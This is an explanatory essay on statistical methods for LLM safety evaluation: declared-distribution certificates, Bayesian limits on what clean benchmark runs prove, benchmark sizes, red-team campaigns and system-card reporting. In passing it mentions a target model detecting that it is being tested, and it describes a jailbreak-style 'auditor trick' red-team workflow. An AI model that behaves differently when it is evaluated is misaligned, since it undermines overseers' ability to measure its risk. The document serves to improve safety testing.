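### What a declared distribution adds

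A statistical certificate can look the same as a benchmark with a valid confidence interval because both use the same arithmetic. Three failures in 500 prompts give the same Clopper-Pearson interval whether the tester drew the prompts from a distribution or took them from a spreadsheet.

The intervals describe different populations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a statistical guide to AI evaluation written for NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's summary of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on a benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, the performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different intervals. If the bank's chatbot always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its failure rate on the 500 benchmark prompts is exactly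 0.6% and needs no interval. Its failure rate on similar prompts is uncertain, because the benchmark could have used a different sample of them. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

Miller justifies an interval for that wider population by treating the benchmark's questions as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". But most benchmark authors choose their questions by hand. If the bank's staff tended to think of tricks that their chatbot already resists, the interval would be too low. Nothing in the data would reveal the error, and nobody could check for it by drawing another 1,000 questions, because the population is hypothetical.

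With a declared distribution, the random draw really happens, so the interval rests on a procedure instead of a supposition. A sceptic can run the same program and test the claim. Each certification can also use new prompts, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the test, although training on other output from the same program would still help. (NIST deals with leaked questions differently. Its evaluation programme of July 2026 keeps the test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.)

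However, declaring a distribution doesn't make it relevant. The bank could learn more from 500 real attempts at fraud than from a certificate covering a billion contrived prompts. The objection is also right about some certificates. A developer with a benchmark of 10,000 prompts could declare it to be the distribution, draw 500 at random and certify the average failure rate. The certificate would be valid, but running all 10,000 prompts would give a better answer. A certificate is worth having when the distribution contains far more prompts than anyone could run and people other than the developer care about the failure rate on it.

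### How far a clean result can shift the odds

A valid interval does not settle how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, bounds this with the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a given testing budget. A benchmark provides its strongest evidence of safety when no prompt produces a failure.

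Let p_u be the failure rate of a model with elevated risk and p_s that of a model with acceptable risk. The probability of n clean answers is (1 − p_u)ⁿ for the first model and (1 − p_s)ⁿ for the second. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of elevated risk by the ratio of the two:

new odds = old odds × [ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]ⁿ

For a fixed number of prompts, a clean benchmark run, meaning one with no harmful outputs, is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model's rate of harmful outputs is either 1%, which is elevated, or 0.5%, which is acceptable, and the two are equally likely before the test. A clean run multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.073, so its probability falls from 50% to about 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable one 0.05%, a clean run multiplies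 the odds by only 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

Solving for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ], which is about ln(1/τ) / (p_u − p_s)

| Effect on the odds of elevated risk | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
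| Divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two kinds of model are equally likely beforehand, the test has to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, even a run with no harmful outputs can't halve those odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

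The table assumes that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, but this choice has little effect on the results. At an elevated rate of 0.1%, a clean run on AdvBench multiplies the odds by 0.77, and would multiply them by 0.59 even if an acceptable model never failed.

Kaur also argues against dismissing benchmarks, on the grounds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a model with elevated risk fails on 0.1% of prompts, one failure in AdvBench's 520 prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54, a larger shift than the clean run's 0.77. If it fails on 1%, the clean run shifts the odds more, but one failure is also evidence of safety, because a model with elevated risk would fail about five times. Both results are then reassuring, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean run could outweigh evidence of danger.

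### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur then calculated what eight published test suites could establish, given their sizes. The suites include XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and SafetyBench (2,100).

Seven of the eight benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms, because they have the 299 prompts needed for a clean run (one with no failures) to show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. None has the 2,995 needed to show a rate below 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of a clean run on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT. At 95% confidence, a clean run on AdvBench shows only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

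Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. The chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A benchmark of the usual size can therefore rarely confirm a developer's report that an update halved the rate of harmful answers, unless the original rate was high.

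The audit's calculation distinguishes the suites only by their number of prompts, so it doesn't compare their quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both points and replies that developers use all eight suites to support the same kind of claim. The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, which favors suites that contain many variations of the same request.

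Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. In wording, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, as expected of tests of harmful requests. It matters more whether they resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

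### Whether certificates escape the ceiling

A statistical certificate is subject to the same limit on evidence as a benchmark, because n clean samples have the same probability at a given failure rate whether they come from a benchmark or a declared distribution. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each C3LLM certificate. If all 50 are clean, the odds that the failure rate is an elevated 1% rather than an acceptable 0.5% are multiplied by 0.78. The same result is much more useful for distinguishing 10% from 5%, where it multiplies the odds by 0.07.

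A certificate's advantage is that the tester can keep generating prompts. AdvBench has only 520, but a program that defines a distribution can produce the 46,049 in the table, or more. The budget still limits how many can be run, and Kaur's argument applies in full beyond that limit.

The ceiling applies only to results that suggest safety. When a model fails often, even a small sample is overwhelming evidence that it is unsafe. For example, if 42 of 50 conversations are catastrophic, that result is about 670 million times as likely with a failure rate of 80% as with one of 40%. This is another reason most published certificates show that a model is unsafe.

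The formula doesn't apply to exact bounds, since they don't depend on sampling answers. If BEAVER proves that a model fails on a prompt at most 0.1% of the time, a rate of 1% on that prompt is impossible, whatever anyone believed before. But the ceiling applies again when the claim is about a distribution of prompts. Suppose a tester proves that a model never fails on any of 520 randomly drawn prompts. A model that always fails on one prompt in 1,000, and never on the others, would still produce this result 59% of the time. Exact bounds on single prompts therefore help a lot when failures are spread thinly over many prompts, but hardly at all when a few rare prompts cause them all.

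### When a red team finds nothing

Kaur extends the same calculation to red teams that adapt their attack as they go. A whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each attempt depends on the ones before. If a campaign succeeds with probability q_u against a model with elevated risk and q_s against an acceptable one, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model has elevated risk by (1 − q_u) / (1 − q_s).

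In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would then divide the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of the acceptable models, one failure would divide the odds by only 1.5, and five failures together would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure in the first case. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make a failed campaign reassuring.

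Estimating q_u requires the red team to attack a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The other rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Even good estimates could be misleading if the target model detects that it is being tested and the reference model doesn't.

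Defences that did well in published tests have often failed against attackers who studied them, so a red team should know how the defence works and be free to adapt its attacks.

### Fixed conversations against sampled ones

Wang and colleagues compared their C3LLM certificates with two fixed tests built from the same questions. In the single-question test, they sent each of a target's 100 questions to the model on its own. In the conversation test, they used the 20 sets of five questions in their original order, each about one person or book. They counted the specifications whose certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the failure rate in the fixed test. The table shows the counts for cybercrime, which has 160 specifications per model.

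| Model | Above the single-question rate | Above the fixed-conversation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 110 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 143 | 17 |
| Mistral Large | 151 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 22 |
| Nova Premier | 44 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that single-question tests substantially underestimate the risk. They also warn that the baselines are "not directly comparable". The main reason is that a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. If a model fails on 5 of the 100 questions and earlier questions have no effect on it, the single-question rate is 5%, but 23% of conversations with five different questions would include a failure. Over half the time, a lower bound certified from 50 conversations would exceed the single-question rate by more than five percentage points. Large numbers in the first column are therefore to be expected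 even if conversation made the model no more dangerous per question.

A fairer test would ask the model the five questions separately and count how often at least one answer is catastrophic. Any remaining difference from the conversations would be due to the context, the jailbreaks in one of the four distributions, or how the program chooses the questions.

The second column is a fairer comparison because the fixed conversations have five questions each, and its counts are much smaller. Some of the remaining cases are due to chance, because each fixed-conversation rate comes from only 20 conversations. If the fixed and sampled conversations both had a true failure rate of 30%, the lower bound would still be more than five points above the fixed rate about 6% of the time, or in about 10 of 160 specifications. Claude's count of 16 is not far above that, while Mistral's is much higher at 38.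 But a quarter of the specifications add jailbreaks, which the fixed conversations don't contain and to which Mistral and DeepSeek are especially vulnerable. A benchmark with jailbreaks might have found much of the same risk.

Wang and colleagues also count only the cases where the fixed test gave a lower rate than the certificate. To judge whether fixed tests are biased or just imprecise, a reader would also need to know in how many cases the fixed rate was above the certified upper bound.

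The counts show that Nova Premier's risk is concentrated on certain targets, not uniformly low as the medians suggest. For chemical and biological targets, its lower bound exceeded the single-question rate by more than five points in 52 of 112 specifications, so the bound was above 5% in all 52. Yet its median lower bound was at most 1.3% under every distribution.

### What developers publish

Developers report safety results in system cards, the documents released with a new model. According to Kaur (2026), a laboratory assembles a set of adversarial prompts, scores the model's answers, and compares the scores with those of earlier versions or with a fixed threshold. These are benchmark results, often accompanied by red teaming.

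Published results seldom include enough figures for a reader to compute a bound. Kaur reviewed nine documents about models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, dated between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for a rate of harmful answers. It came from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts were a random sample, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts would run from 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per answer, which matters more to users, is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

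Later system cards may be better, but there is little sign that they contain certificates. Kaur wrote in July 2026 that a claim to divide the odds of elevated risk by ten would be stronger than any in current cards. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a certified rate for each checker and prompt distribution, and that anyone who adopts an open-weight model could recompute it.

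Developers could improve their cards without adopting certificates. Kaur proposes a template that includes the exact number of failures and trials, the number of answers per prompt, how strongly results for related prompts agree, and an upper bound on the failure rate. A laboratory already has most of these figures when it finishes a test. No settled standard requires them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

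### Choosing and combining the methods

Red teaming is the right method when nobody yet knows how a model fails, or when one failure is enough to stop a release. For example, if a model has once given correct instructions for making a nerve agent, its developer can act without first computing a confidence interval for the failure rate.

Benchmarks are best for comparing models, or versions of one model, on fairly common behaviour. Fixed prompts help because a hard prompt is usually hard for both models, so it has less effect on the difference between their scores. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores on the same questions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. Even then, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, a tester needs about 730 questions for an 80% chance of detecting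 a difference of three percentage points. (Miller's paper gives a reduction of a third and 969 questions because of an arithmetic error.) A tester can get the same advantage with a certificate by giving both models the same sampled prompts.

A certificate is worth obtaining when someone else has to rely on the failure rate. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot could specify the distribution of test questions and the highest acceptable failure rate in the contract, then run the test itself. That rate has to be high enough to verify by sampling, and the hospital needs a reason to think that its patients' questions will resemble the test questions.

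The three methods work well in sequence. After the bank's red team discovers the auditor trick, a tester can write a program that varies the attacker's claimed job, excuse and wording. If 200 of 500 prompts from this program succeed, the trick works between 36% and 44% of the time, so the weakness is general rather than specific to one wording. The developer then retrains the model and tests it on 2,995 new prompts from the program. If none succeeds, this certifies with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.1%. A benchmark of ordinary customers' questions can then show whether the model has started to refuse genuine auditors. Finally, the red team attacks again, because the certificate covers only the tricks that the program can produce.

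None of this shows what happens when real customers use the chatbot. To study that, NIST's ARIA programme combines model tests and red teaming with field tests, in which people use the system in realistic settings, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Field tests can uncover harms that nobody thought to put in a specification, such as customers trusting a wrong answer because the chatbot sounds confident.
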